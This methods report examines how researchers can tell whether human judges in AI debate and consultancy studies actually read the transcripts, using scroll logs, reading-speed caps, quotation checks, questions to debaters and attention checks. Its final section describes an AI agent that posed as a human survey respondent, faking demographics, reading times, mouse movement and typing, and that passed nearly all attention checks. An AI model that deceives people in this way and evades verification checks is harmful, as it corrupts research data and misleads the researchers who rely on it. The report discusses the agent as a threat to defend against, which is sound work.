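The reading depth is 500 ÷ 720, or 69%. This judge took 116 seconds, or 372 words per minute, and would pass a cap of 400 words per minute averaged over the whole debate, but the reading depth shows that they rushed through turns 3 to 5. Researchers can also calculate reading depth for each speaker, which gives 61% for A and 78% for B. The separate scores distinguish a judge who reads only one side from one who reads half of each, since both would score about 50% overall.

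The result depends on the assumed reading speed and on how much of the 30 seconds on turn 6 the judge spent reading. At 238 words per minute, the average for non-fiction, instead of 400, the depth falls to 59%. If the verdict buttons are just below turn 6, the judge may have spent most of the 30 seconds deciding. With only five seconds of reading there, the depth at 400 words per minute would be 60%.

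The example assumes that only one turn is visible at a time. When several are visible, the script has to divide the time among them. Lagun and colleagues multiplied the seconds by the share of the screen an item filled and by the share of the item that was visible. Suppose that for ten seconds turn 3 is fully visible and fills 60% of the screen, while turn 4 is half visible and fills 30%. Turn 3 gets 10 × 0.6 × 1 = 6 seconds and turn 4 gets 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5 seconds. These add up to only 7.5 seconds, so researchers would have to rescale them before comparing them with a reading rate.

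### Making judges open every turn

Liu and colleagues' interface controls how judges move through the transcript instead of only recording it. All six turns start out collapsed, and the judge has to open each one, wait out its countdown and mark it as read before opening the next. Judges can reread earlier turns. After marking the sixth turn, the judge chooses a side, rates their confidence from 1 to 7 and can explain the choice. Judges first practice on a four-turn debate with the same controls and countdowns totaling 16 seconds.

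This design prevents judges from skipping a turn without opening it, and the authors hoped that people would read while they waited. But it also removes the most direct evidence of skipping. If the countdown is set at 600 words per minute and the score is based on 400, a judge gets two-thirds of the credit for a turn just by waiting, so no judge's reading depth can fall below 67%. The judge in the invented debate would have had to wait 12 seconds on turns 3 and 4 and 10 seconds on turn 5. Even if they read nothing more, their reading depth would rise from 69% to 84%.

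The remaining signal is the delay between the end of the countdown and the click. On a 120-word turn, the countdown lasts 12 seconds. A judge reading at 400 words per minute needs 18 seconds and would click about six seconds after the countdown ends, while an average reader of non-fiction would click about 18 seconds after it ends. A judge who clicks immediately has almost certainly not finished the turn. Unlike the cap on the whole debate, this delay helps identify which turns a judge did not finish.

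Liu and colleagues say an immediate click may indicate insufficient reading, but their paper reports no analysis of such clicks. They neither excluded judges for clicking immediately nor compared verdicts by how quickly judges clicked. They have released participants' responses, so other researchers could do the analysis if the release includes the time of each click.

Such an analysis could misread early clicks, because the interface lets a judge click through the whole debate at the earliest opportunity and then go back to read it. Immediate clicks on the last two turns are less concerning than on earlier turns, because the debaters could not introduce new evidence there. A late click, like any long response time, proves little about whether the judge was reading.

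*A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, by the same team (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues), proposes a standard for recording debates that includes the full transcript, the evidence, the verdict and the judge's reasons. The team wants the data to support models of how judges change their minds from turn to turn, but the proposed standard does not include when the judge opened each turn or how long it was visible.

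### Comparing visibility with eye movements

Researchers can check whether people read what is on their screens by comparing browser logs with eye tracking, which *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (Jakobi, Reich and colleagues, 2026) describes as a gold standard in reading research. An eye tracker records many times a second where a person is looking. Software groups these recordings into fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, and matches them to words or passages. Eye tracking is also inexact, because different algorithms can put the start and end of a fixation at quite different times.

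Kong, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Getting the Most from Eye-Tracking*, made the comparison with nine people, mostly recruited through a university's staff mailing lists. Each received eight email newsletters containing between 3 and 30 short messages. The researchers noted which message the person was looking at in each second and tried to predict this from the browser log. They first tried simple rules, such as dividing each second among the messages by how much of the window each filled. For messages that people looked at for at least ten seconds, this rule's estimate of reading time was off by 43% on average. It identified only half of the messages that people had skimmed or read in detail. Assuming that people read whatever is nearest the mouse pointer gave a reading-time error of 46%.

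A neural network that made a prediction for every second from scrolling, mouse position and layout reduced the error to 27% and identified 68% of the messages that people had read. A model given only totals for the whole session had an error of 61%, which is a reason to keep the detailed log. Large studies of news readers often use totals. Grinberg (2018), for example, reduced each of 7.7 million page views to three summary statistics.

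Kong and colleagues classed reading faster than 400 words per minute as skipping and reading at 200 to 400 as skimming. By that standard, the average adult skims non-fiction, so their figures for "reading in detail" describe unusually slow reading. These labels do not affect the errors in reading time, however.

Lagun and colleagues asked 30 people to look up facts on a phone, using prepared pages of search results, and got usable eye-tracking data from 24. The time a result was visible correlated with the time people looked at it at 0.57, or at 0.69 when both were expressed as shares of the time spent on all results. Visibility thus accounted for about a third to a half of the variation in looking time. When the researchers sorted the results into ten groups and compared the averages, the correlation for shares rose to 0.97. Visibility can therefore be a poor measure of how long one judge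 looked at one turn, even when it tracks average looking time closely.

The same experiment shows that text can stay on screen for much longer than people spend reading it. Some pages included a box of facts about the subject of the search. The box was visible for about four seconds on average when it contained the answer and 5.4 seconds when it did not, but people looked at it for only about 0.6 seconds in either case. Visibility data alone would have shown a clear difference between the two conditions, even though viewing time was almost the same. Similarly, if consultancy transcripts stay on screen longer than debate transcripts, judges may not be spending more time reading them.

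In *Modeling Sub-Document Attention Using Viewport Time*, Grusky, Jahani and colleagues (2017) analyzed a much larger sample of 1.2 million reading sessions on a news site. They estimated attention to each part of an article from what was visible on screen, and checked the estimates against known reading rates instead of eye movements. This check can show that the estimates are plausible for readers in general, but not that a particular person read a particular paragraph.

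These findings come from searchers and newsletter readers, who look for items that interest them and ignore the rest. A debate judge has a reason to read everything, so the gap between what is visible and what is read may be smaller for conscientious judges, but this report is about disengaged ones.

### Predicting the quality of work from logs

In studies of crowd work, researchers have tested whether logs predict good answers without determining where people looked. In their first experiment, Rzeszotarski and Kittur asked workers to tick the nouns in lists of 40 words and counted a submission as a pass if at least 80% of the words were right. Their model correctly classified 78.3% of 185 submissions as passes or fails using only the amount of scrolling, the amount of mouse movement, and the difference between the time Mechanical Turk recorded and the time they recorded themselves. Labeling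 every submission a pass would have been correct for 63% of them, since 116 were passes.

That is a real improvement, but only 21 people produced those submissions. The researchers tested the model on submissions it had not seen, but not necessarily on new workers, so it may have partly learned to recognize individuals. Adding each worker's identity raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.33 to 0.89, which shows how consistent each worker's scores were.

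Their reading test is closer to a debate judge's task. Workers read a passage about Marie Curie or the first voyages around the world and answered nine questions. Across 63 submissions, the correlation between actual scores and those predicted from the logs was 0.26, so the logs accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. The authors suggest that scrolling and mouse movement reflected workers returning to the passage to check answers. If so, scrolling was useful mainly as a sign of rereading, not of having reached the end.

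Later work has moved to tasks that resemble judging. *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (2018) presents three models that use behavior to predict whether people correctly judge the relevance of search results. All of this research predicts accuracy, which depends on ability and difficulty as well as effort. If a judge read every word of a misleading debate and still answered incorrectly, a model that had predicted a correct answer from that reading would be counted as wrong, even though the log had recorded the reading accurately.

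### Large screens, phones, screen readers and rereading

On a large monitor, a 700-word debate may fit on one screen, in which case the judge never needs to scroll and every turn is visible throughout. If the judge in the invented debate read in exactly the same way on such a screen, a script that divided the 116 seconds among the turns by length would calculate a reading depth of 100%. Judges with large screens should not be penalized for not scrolling, but their visibility data is nearly useless.

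Researchers can recover some information about what judges read by showing one turn at a time, as Liu and colleagues did. *Tell Me Without Telling Me* (2025) used a finer method, BubbleView, to record what people looked at in charts. BubbleView blurs an image and lets people click to see small areas clearly. Blurring a transcript and revealing one sentence per click would give a similar record, but it would also slow reading and make comparing turns more tedious, which could discourage careful judges as well as careless ones.

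Scroll position gives a more precise indication of what a judge is reading on a phone, because less text fits on the screen. Even so, in the phone experiment, people spent almost 70% of their viewing time on the top half of the screen and 14% on the bottom third. They also tended to scroll in short movements, which kept the second and third search results visible for longer than the first. A turn's position on the page can therefore change how long it is visible, even if the judge reads every turn with equal care. The same transcript may take ten swipes on a phone and none on a desktop, so researchers should convert scrolling distances to a share of the text before comparing devices.

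When a judge uses a screen reader, which reads text aloud for people who are blind or have low vision, the text visible on the page doesn't show what the judge has read. The judge may hear the whole debate while the page barely moves, and may never touch the mouse. Many experienced users also listen at speeds that would sound rushed to other people. Researchers should ask about screen readers at the start and not apply any rule based on scrolling to judges who use them.

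Some judges skim first and read properly afterward. *ScrollTest* (2022) describes earlier research which found that readers often skip large blocks of text and then scroll back. A rule based on the first pass would flag these judges, so a reading-depth score should total the time each turn was visible across all visits up to the verdict. Returning to an earlier turn is often a good sign, because the judge may be comparing a rebuttal with the claim it answers, but it can also mean that the judge was confused.

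### Judges who stop after the first speaker

Deciding after reading only one side of a debate is a form of disengagement. When judges can scroll freely, the log should show high reading depth for one speaker and low depth for the other. When the interface makes judges open every turn, researchers may be tempted to infer one-sided reading from the verdicts, for instance from the speaking-order gap in Liu and colleagues' study. Judges in that study were correct 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Among the 72 judges who read debates without added rhetorical tricks, the figures were 75% and 32%.

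Early stopping could produce the overall gap. Suppose that a share *s* of judges stop reading and side with the first speaker, while the rest are right with probability *a* in either order. Then

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *a* = 0.63 when the true side speaks first

(1 − *s*) × *a* = 0.41 when it speaks second.

Subtracting gives *s* = 0.22, so 22% of judges behaving this way would be enough to explain the numbers. But other explanations also fit them.

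The apparent effect of speaking order may instead reflect differences in difficulty between the stories. There were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order throughout. The true side spoke first in two and second in the other two. Two stories per order are too few to separate the effect of order from everything else, although Liu and colleagues argue that this balance does so. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% where it spoke second. The last two stories had the same speaking order but differed by 22 points, which is as large as the effect attributed to order.

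The stories come from a website where readers vote on who is guilty, and those votes are some evidence against this explanation. Counting only guilty votes for the culprit or the innocent suspect used in the debate, the culprit received 84% and 53% in the two stories where the true side later spoke first, and 58% and 86% in the other two. The original mysteries were thus about equally hard in the two pairs. However, the judges read only selected facts and arguments written by an AI model, and these may have been more misleading in some stories than in others.

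Even if order did matter, that would not show that judges had stopped reading, because a judge can read all six turns and still interpret the later ones in light of the first account. Stopping after the opening turn would also be an odd explanation. That turn presents facts without accusing anyone, so the judge would have read no argument for the side they chose. A judge who read nothing might pick whichever side appeared first among the answers, which would be disengagement but unrelated to the first speaker's case.

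To distinguish skimming from bias toward the first speaker, researchers would need to present each story in both orders, assign judges to an order at random, and record the time spent on every turn. If the preference for the first speaker appeared mainly among judges who clicked past the second speaker's turns as soon as the countdown ended, skimming would be the likely cause. If it were just as strong among judges who spent long enough on those turns to read them, bias would seem more likely.

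## Checking quotations and questioning the debaters

Checking the quotations that debaters offer as proof and asking the debaters for answers or another round are better evidence of a judge's doubt than a log of every turn the judge read. The log does not show whether the judge doubted anything in those turns.

### What a mark on a quotation guarantees

When the judge cannot see the source, verified quotations are the only part of the transcript the judge can accept without trusting a debater. The debater picks a passage, software checks whether it appears in the source, and the judge sees a mark if the words match. Michael and colleagues highlighted these quotations and also listed them in a side panel in story order, so that the judge could follow the plot.

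Khan and colleagues had their AI debaters put tags around quotations. Software then searched the story for an exact match to each tagged quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It showed matching quotations in green and tagged quotations that didn't match in yellow, and left untagged quotations unmarked. Khan and colleagues instructed judges to trust only the verified quotations.

The mark guarantees that the quoted words are in the story, but not that the debater has explained them correctly. The character speaking may be lying, or the next sentence may reverse the meaning. A judge has to read the surrounding text to rule out these possibilities.

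Web citations gave judges less protection in the study by Rahman and colleagues. The researchers gave the debaters search results for each claim, including pages of misinformation, and used the AI model GPT-4o to expand the search engine's short extracts. The debaters then tagged what they wanted to present as evidence and added a web address. These tags are much weaker support than a match found by software, because they show only that a debater called something evidence. The judges had no access to the sources, so they could not check the wording or the context.

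### The checking rate

The checking rate is the share of quotations that the judge examined:

checking rate = quotations opened, or compared with their context ÷ quotations shown.

The count of quotations shown should leave out repeats. In Michael and colleagues' study, 35% of the text that AI debaters quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters. If a judge sees 20 quotations, including seven repeats, and opens each of the 13 different ones once, the share opened is 65% with repeats counted and 100% without them.

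In all three interfaces described above, the judge sees the whole quotation but cannot open the surrounding text. To see more, the judge has to ask a debater to extend the quotation, which Michael and colleagues recommended to their judges in feedback sessions. A researcher could count these requests by hand in the transcripts, and could do the same for Khan and colleagues' interactive sessions.

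Judges in the study by Parrish and colleagues had access to the story for a limited time. A script could have recorded whether they searched for a quotation or scrolled to the place it came from. Judges in the studies by Liu and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues had no source text to check. None of the six main debate studies appears to have published how often judges checked quotations.

A new interface could put the text surrounding each quotation behind a button and log each click. But this would change the experiment, because the judge is supposed to know less than the debaters. Michael and colleagues' human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Quotations can be up to 250 characters long, and showing another 250 characters on either side of one that long would triple the text the judge could read.

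### Why a low rate is hard to interpret

A judge may leave quotations unopened for good reasons. The software has already confirmed the wording, so only the context remains to be checked, and that is often not in dispute. In a debate, a judge can also reasonably move on if the opponent had a chance to object to a quotation and didn't.

A few quotations also tend to settle the question. Suppose a transcript contains nine quotations and the debaters agree on what seven of them mean. A careful judge might open only the other two, or 22%. A judge who opened the first two and stopped would have the same rate. Researchers could tell these judges apart by deciding in advance which quotations matter most, but they would need people who know the story.

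A high rate can also mislead, because a click takes less than a second and doesn't show that the judge read the context. At 400 words per minute, 100 words of context take 15 seconds to read, so opening the context for two seconds should not count as a check.

Flagging every judge who opens no quotations would also flag many careful judges. If careful judges have an independent 10% chance of opening each of the nine quotations, 39% of them will open none.

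### How often readers open sources elsewhere

Readers outside debate studies seldom open sources. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) recorded clicks on references in the English Wikipedia for a month. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page views overall, 0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on mobile. Clicks were more common on shorter and lower-quality pages, which suggests that people open a reference when the article does not tell them what they want to know.

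Readers of AI-written answers behave similarly. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), Pew Research Center analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults, who clicked on a source cited in the AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

Researchers cannot use these figures to set a threshold for judges, because the figures count clicks per page rather than per reference, and because the readers wanted information, whereas a judge is paid to decide between conflicting claims. Judges would probably check more often. But the figures show that people who read a page with interest usually open none of its sources, so researchers should expect many counts of zero even from attentive judges.

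### Questions as a sign of scrutiny

A judge's questions often reveal more than clicks because their wording shows what the judge has understood. Michael and colleagues published transcripts in which different judges considered the same question under different protocols. The question was why a Russian spy in a story sells weapons to two Cubans, and the correct answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats. The researchers picked these transcripts as illustrations, so they may not be typical.

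In the debate, the judge first gave the wrong answer a 70% probability and wrongly complained that the other debater's evidence did not mention weapons. The judge later admitted the mistake, writing "not sure where I was mentally last week". A timer probably would not have caught this lapse, since the judge could return to the debate days later, but the question revealed it.

The same judge then twice asked the debater on the wrong side for the full text around a quotation and got only fragments. The judge eventually noticed that the other side's evidence came later in the story and that nobody had contested it, and chose the correct answer with 99% confidence after three rounds. Comparing the positions of two quotations was an important check here, but a checking rate based on clicks would have missed it because it required no click.

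The consultancy judge worked harder but chose the wrong answer, giving it a 60% probability. The adviser made 11 speeches for that answer. The judge demanded highlighted quotations in place of unverified ones, asked what a dishonest debater would say for the other side, and requested the first and last 500 characters of the story. The judge suspected that evidence was missing, but the adviser never quoted the passage in which the spy plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car.

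Counting questions would rank the second judge far above the first. It would also give every message equal weight, although one of the consultancy judge's replies was just "go for it". Researchers who use questions as an indicator should therefore read them and record what the judge asked for in each. Asking for evidence that could contradict the speaker is a better sign of scrutiny than asking for a summary.

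Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) give a formal reason for this distinction in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. They model a person who questions an AI system and accepts its claim only after enough checks have passed. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the system answers. For example, if a conference schedule has to meet 50 requirements and fails at least one, checking one at random will expose a failure at least 2% of the time. A question that only asks for clarification can help the person choose the next check, but it does not count as evidence.

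By this standard, most questions in a consultancy are weak checks, because the adviser chooses what to reveal in reply. Michael and colleagues' judges partly got around this by asking for passages from parts of the story that the adviser had not covered, sometimes at random. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and an adviser could quote 500 per round. If a single passage would settle the question and fits within one 500-character block, a random request has about a 1.8% chance of finding it, and four requests for different blocks have about a 7% chance.

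More checks are not always better. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the person rejects a claim as soon as one check fails, so each extra check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If a person wrongly fails 5% of checks on true claims, a true claim will survive ten checks only about 60% of the time. The paper has no data on people, so it doesn't show how often real judges make such mistakes.

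### The price of another round

Asking for another round may also be a sign of scrutiny, at least when the judge decides how long the session lasts. Khan and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues fixed the number at three, so rounds show nothing about effort in their studies. Michael and colleagues left the choice to the judge and scored each judge by

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × *t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is zero. Leaving aside the charge for rounds, a judge who says 50% scores −1. A judge who says 90% scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong. Judges get the highest average score by stating what they really believe.

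Suppose that a judge is 95% sure after some rounds and that this confidence is accurate. The expected score for stopping, before the charge for rounds already used, is

0.95 × log₂(0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05) = −0.286.

If the judge expects another round to move the probability to either 98% or 92%, with equal chances, the expected score improves to −0.272. The charge of 0.05 then lowers it to −0.322, so stopping is better. A judge who is more than about 99.4% sure should always stop, because even a round that was certain to reveal the answer would improve the expected score by less than the charge.

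But a judge who is 95% confident should sometimes continue. Suppose instead that the next round has a 10% chance of lowering the judge's confidence to 50% and a 90% chance of raising it to 100%. The expected score for continuing is then −0.15, including the charge, which is well above the −0.286 for stopping. A judge may be closer to this second case after the first round of a debate, when neither side has answered the other. The record would show the same confidence and the same number of rounds in both cases.

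Michael and colleagues set the 0.05 penalty for another round so that a judge who was 90% confident would gain from continuing even if the round added only two percentage points of confidence. Judges still often stopped too soon. The researchers suggest that the time and effort of judging another round, which the scoring rule left out, may have discouraged judges from continuing. If so, some early stopping was disengagement in the sense used here. They also found that in 8% of wrong debate verdicts and 4% of wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had switched sides and immediately ended the session, so no one could challenge the new view.

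The table shows how long sessions lasted and how much information judges gained from them. One bit moves a judge from 50% confidence in the correct answer to certainty.

| Protocol | Sessions | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round (limit 500) | Bits gained per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, human debaters | 154 | 2.7 | 362 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy, human adviser | 96 | 4.0 | 402 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
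| Debate, AI debaters | 87 | 3.8 | 127 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy, AI adviser | 76 | 4.2 | 169 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

Judges asked for the fewest rounds in the setting where they learned the most. Consultancy judges probably asked for more rounds because it was hard to get a straight answer, so the extra rounds are poor evidence that they were more diligent.

The scores are also a poor measure of effort. A judge who answered 50% at the start without reading anything would have scored −1, which is higher than the average in every protocol except debate between people. Michael and colleagues advised judges facing AI debaters to consider stopping with low confidence if they were learning little, and a judge who followed this advice would look much like one who had given up.

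### Comparing questions between protocols

Question counts are not comparable between a consultancy and a debate that the judge only reads. Carro and colleagues' study used this combination, so every judge in its main debate arm has a count of zero, regardless of effort. Dividing by the number of rounds or words does not help, because the count is still zero.

Software that counts questions in finished consultancy transcripts can also attribute an AI model's questions to the human judge. In Khan and colleagues' static consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the adviser, and a person then read the exchange and gave the verdict.

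The comparison remains unfair even when judges can ask questions under both protocols, because debaters challenge each other, and a debate judge may therefore ask less while giving the arguments the same thought. Study rules can also determine how much judges write. Rahman and colleagues required written feedback of a minimum length after every round, so willing and reluctant judges cannot be told apart by whether they left a comment.

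After the consultancy phase of that study, Rahman and colleagues chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debate phase, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This selection, rather than the protocol, could also explain better questions in the debate phase. Question counts are safest for comparing judges within one protocol, under the same rules and with similar material.

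### How far checking shows weighing

Quotation checks and questions to the debaters can indicate engagement because they are hard to explain unless the judge weighed some of the evidence. A judge who asks why a quotation stops in the middle of a conversation must have read it and noticed a gap.

Judges' errors also suggest that scrutiny matters. In 14% of the wrong consultancy verdicts in Khan and colleagues' study, the judge sided with an incorrect consultant who offered no plausible evidence. A judge who asked for evidence and considered the reply would have had a good chance of avoiding this mistake.

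How judges use quotations is also a sensible indicator of scrutiny. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, acting as a judge, was less accurate when the debaters could argue but not quote, and more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. People may respond differently, but most of the human judges surveyed in the same study said they relied mainly on quotations.

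However, Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate in interactive debates, where they could question the debaters, and in static ones. Checking the quotations shown also could not have caught many of the judges' errors. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater on the correct side had chosen quotations poorly, often leaving out one that would have settled the matter.

Coaching weakens the indicator further. Michael and colleagues taught their judges to ask for longer quotations and for evidence against the other answer, so a judge could make these requests out of habit. Judges who learn that researchers reward checking can also click on every quotation and paste the same question into every round.

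Instead of counting how often judges check quotations, researchers can change the verification marks and see whether verdicts change. Khan and colleagues did this with AI judges, relabeling one side's verified quotations as unverified. Under the first instructions, accuracy stayed about the same whichever side lost its marks, so the judges were ignoring them. Under stricter instructions, accuracy was high when the incorrect side lost its marks and low when the correct side did. A similar experiment with people would show whether judges as a group pay attention to verification, but it could not identify which individuals ignore it.

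A judge's specific question about a disputed quotation is good reason to keep a verdict flagged under a time limit. If a judge asked no questions and checked no quotations, that alone is not enough to flag an individual verdict, because too many careful judges will have done the same.

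## Attention and comprehension checks

An attention check has a correct answer, so researchers don't have to infer from a timer or a log whether the judge read something. But a correct answer shows only that the judge read the text needed to answer it, which for some checks is a single line unrelated to the debate.

### What each kind of check tests

| Check | What the judge has to read | What else it tests |
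|---|---|---|
| Instructed-response item, such as "choose option three" | The item itself | Obedience |
| Comprehension check before the task | The instructions | Reasoning about what the task requires |
| Recall check after the transcript | The passage that contains the answer | Memory |
| Planted trial, a debate with a plain right answer | The decisive argument | Reasoning |

An instructed-response item catches people who click through a questionnaire without reading it. In 2009, Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko introduced a longer version that hides the instruction in a paragraph above an ordinary-looking question. A judge can pass either version and then skip the whole transcript, or fail it because the item seems silly and still read the debate carefully.

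Liu and colleagues required judges to pass a comprehension check to take part in their study. They asked judges what their objective was, and the right answer was to choose the side accusing the actual culprit. Judges had two attempts, and those who failed both were excluded without pay. If the question had four options, someone guessing would have passed half the time. The check came before the debate, so it cannot show whether a judge went on to read the debate.

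A planted trial is the check most like the judge's real work. Researchers could write a debate in which one debater admits in the last round that a verified quotation contradicts their answer. Anyone who reads that far should choose the other side. A judge who guesses has a one in two chance of passing one planted trial and a one in eight chance of passing all three if there are three. The correct side should speak second, in case careless judges favor the first speaker. In a consultancy, the adviser should be plainly wrong, because otherwise a judge who accepts everything would pass.

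Planted trials add little work when each judge sees many debates. Khan and colleagues' judges gave about 45 verdicts each, so one planted trial would have added about 2% to their work. Liu and colleagues' judges each read one debate, so a planted trial would have required a second. The practice round in that study could have partly replaced a planted trial, since every judge read the same short debate with a known answer. But the researchers used it to teach the judges, with immediate feedback, and did not treat the answers as data.

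### Failure rates on online panels

The same check can produce very different failure rates depending on how researchers score it. In *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility*, Dietrich, Ko and Shiran (2026) used Prolific participants to study how television news presents congresswomen. Their first experiment included a factual question with an instruction embedded in it. Under the rule they had registered, only the 1,961 of 2,731 participants who followed the instruction passed, a failure rate of 28%. An early trial run showed that attentive people often answered the factual question instead. The researchers revised the rule before estimating any effects, and 2,619 participants passed, a failure rate of 4%.

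The 658 people who passed only under the revised rule made up almost a quarter of the sample. Many of them had apparently read the question but missed or ignored the instruction, so the strict rule measured whether people followed the instruction more than whether they read the question. In the second experiment, Dietrich and colleagues used an instructed-response item, which 6.3% of 3,845 participants failed.

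Attentive people also make mistakes. Participants in the second experiment were asked whether a politician had appeared alone or beside someone else, with a picture showing the answer still on the screen. Even so, 3.5% of those in the solo conditions and 6.7% of those in the shared-screen conditions answered incorrectly.

Separate checks agree poorly partly because attentive participants sometimes slip. Suppose that a tenth of participants read nothing and guess among four options, while everyone else slips on one item in 20. About 12% will fail the first item, but roughly half of those people will pass a second one. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances recommended in 2014 that surveys measure attention with several items instead of one.

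### A story check that almost everyone passed

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked each judge, "What happened in the story?" For the necklace debate, the right answer was "A valuable necklace went missing". The wrong answers were the same for all four stories: someone had canceled a planned meeting, a missing item had been returned, and a witness had written a confession. Only 2 of the 400 judges failed the check.

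This result is weak evidence that the judges read the debates. Both sides opened by retelling the case and accused no one until the third turn, so a judge could answer correctly after skipping every accusation and rebuttal.

A judge might be able to answer correctly without reading even the first turn. Judges know from the instructions that their task is to identify a culprit, and a missing necklace is the option that most obviously involves one. People who had read only the instructions would probably do better than the 25% expected from random guessing.

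The reading-speed cap removed 29 judges, while only two failed the story check. If non-readers had guessed at random, three-quarters of them would have failed the story check, so two failures would suggest about three non-readers. If Liu and colleagues applied the two rules in the order they list them, all 29 judges removed by the cap had passed the story check, whereas random guessing would have produced about seven passes. These judges evidently knew or could work out what the case was about, but they may have skimmed everything after the opening.

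Making a question harder does not by itself make it a good attention check. Liu and colleagues later asked judges which side had used a biased style of argument, and only 88 of the 297 who saw a manipulated debate identified the right side. Answering that question requires reading the later turns, but it also requires recognizing biased rhetoric, which many careful readers cannot do.

### A question between the debate and the verdict

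Carro and colleagues asked their check question after the debate and before the final verdict. They chose an uncontroversial point about the topic so that the question would not suggest either answer.

It can be hard to find an undisputed point that a judge could learn only from the transcript. The judges had already seen the two competing statements, which have much in common. In the example about supersonic aircraft, both statements concern United States policy in the 1970s, so a question about the country or the decade would test only whether the judge had read the statements.

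Asking comprehension questions before the verdict can also change the verdict. A judge who skimmed the debate and cannot answer may go back, if the survey allows it, and reread more of the debate than the answer requires. The verdict is then better informed, but the study has measured the effect of debate combined with a prompt to reread. Even a judge who cannot go back learns that someone is checking, and may think harder about the verdict.

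Sending inattentive judges back to the text could raise accuracy enough to matter. If attentive judges are right 84% of the time and a fifth of verdicts are guesses, getting half of the guessers to read properly raises accuracy from 77.2% to 80.6%. This increase would bias a comparison of debate and consultancy mainly if it differed between the two. In Carro and colleagues' study, consultancy judges chatted with the adviser on a separate platform before returning to the survey, so they may have found it harder than debate judges did to go back to the text.

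Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the questions after the verdict, on a page that hides the transcript and does not let the judge change the answer. The delay is short, but a judge who has just chosen a side may remember that side's points better, so the questions should cover both sides.

### A better recall check for debates

A recall check should cover the end of the debate, because a judge who stops early misses it. The simplest design has one question about each speaker's last turn. Neither question should have an answer that makes one side look stronger.

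Questions about facts alone are poor checks in a format like Liu and colleagues', where rebuttals cannot introduce new evidence. Someone who read only the openings may already know where the colonel left his coat. A better check is to ask which piece of evidence a speaker discussed in the last turn. For the necklace debate, the options for both speakers could be the heel marks in the carpet, the purse, the colonel's coat and the large pockets of his suit. All four come from the story, so recognizing a word is not enough to answer correctly. The researcher would have to ensure that each last turn discusses only one of them.

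Using the same options twice makes guessing slightly easier. A judge who assumes that the two answers differ has a 1 in 12 (8.3%) chance of guessing both, instead of 1 in 16.

With independent four-option questions, the chance of guessing *n* answers in a row correctly is (1 ÷ 4)ⁿ. The table compares this with the pass rate of careful judges who get each question right 95% of the time. For a test of memory, 95% is probably high, since Dietrich and colleagues' participants did about that well with the answer in front of them.

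| Rule | Guessers who pass | Careful judges who pass |
|---|---|---|
| One question, correct | 25% | 95% |
| Two questions, both correct | 6.3% | 90% |
| Three questions, all correct | 1.6% | 86% |
| Three questions, at least two correct | 15.6% | 99% |

Requiring correct answers to all three questions screens out nearly all guessers but also fails one careful judge in seven. Accepting two out of three passes almost every careful judge and still screens out about five guessers in six. With only two questions, researchers could record the score as 0, 1 or 2 and treat a single error as weak evidence of disengagement.

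A pilot can show whether the comprehension questions work. One group reads the whole debate and another reads everything except the last two turns. If the second group does much better than chance (25%), the answers appear elsewhere in the debate or are easy to guess. If the first group does badly, the questions are too hard.

A consultancy has only one speaker, so its check questions would have to come from the adviser's last two turns. Researchers should pilot these questions separately and adjust them until people who read the whole transcript pass at about the same rate as in debate. Otherwise the check will flag careful judges more often under one protocol than under the other.

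### Written answers

A written answer is harder to guess than a multiple-choice one, but a minimum length does little to ensure that it means anything. Rahman and colleagues required at least 50 characters of feedback per round, or about ten words. A judge could meet that requirement in any debate by writing "Both sides made good points, but I need more proof."

The content of a judge's written explanation is more useful than its length. A judge who mentions a particular piece of evidence must have read at least the passage where it appears. Of the 369 judges in Liu and colleagues' analysis, 242 wrote the optional explanation. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But this difference does not show that they read more carefully, because physical evidence may have been a better guide to the culprit than motive or opportunity. Researchers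 also cannot assume that the 127 judges who left the box empty were careless.

A more demanding prompt would ask for the strongest point from the side the judge rejected. A judge who stopped after one speaker would struggle to answer, and a stock phrase would be easy to spot. Scorers should not know whether the verdict was correct, or they may read a sensible reason into a lucky guess. It is harder to hide whether the judge saw a debate or a consultancy, since an answer about a rejected side will often reveal it. The prompt would also need different wording in a consultancy, because only one side has spoken.

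### Chatbots and automated agents

A judge who gives the transcript to a chatbot can pass every check described so far. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that software can also complete surveys without a person. He built an agent that reads each survey page, sends the questions to an AI model and enters the answers. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, the agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also read short scenarios and answered comprehension questions about them, a task similar to a judge's recall check.

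The agent imitated a person throughout. It had an invented age, education and income, and it took its earlier answers into account. It simulated reading times to suit its education level, moved the mouse, and typed one key at a time, making and correcting errors. An agent like this could defeat minimum-time requirements and scroll logs as well as attention checks.

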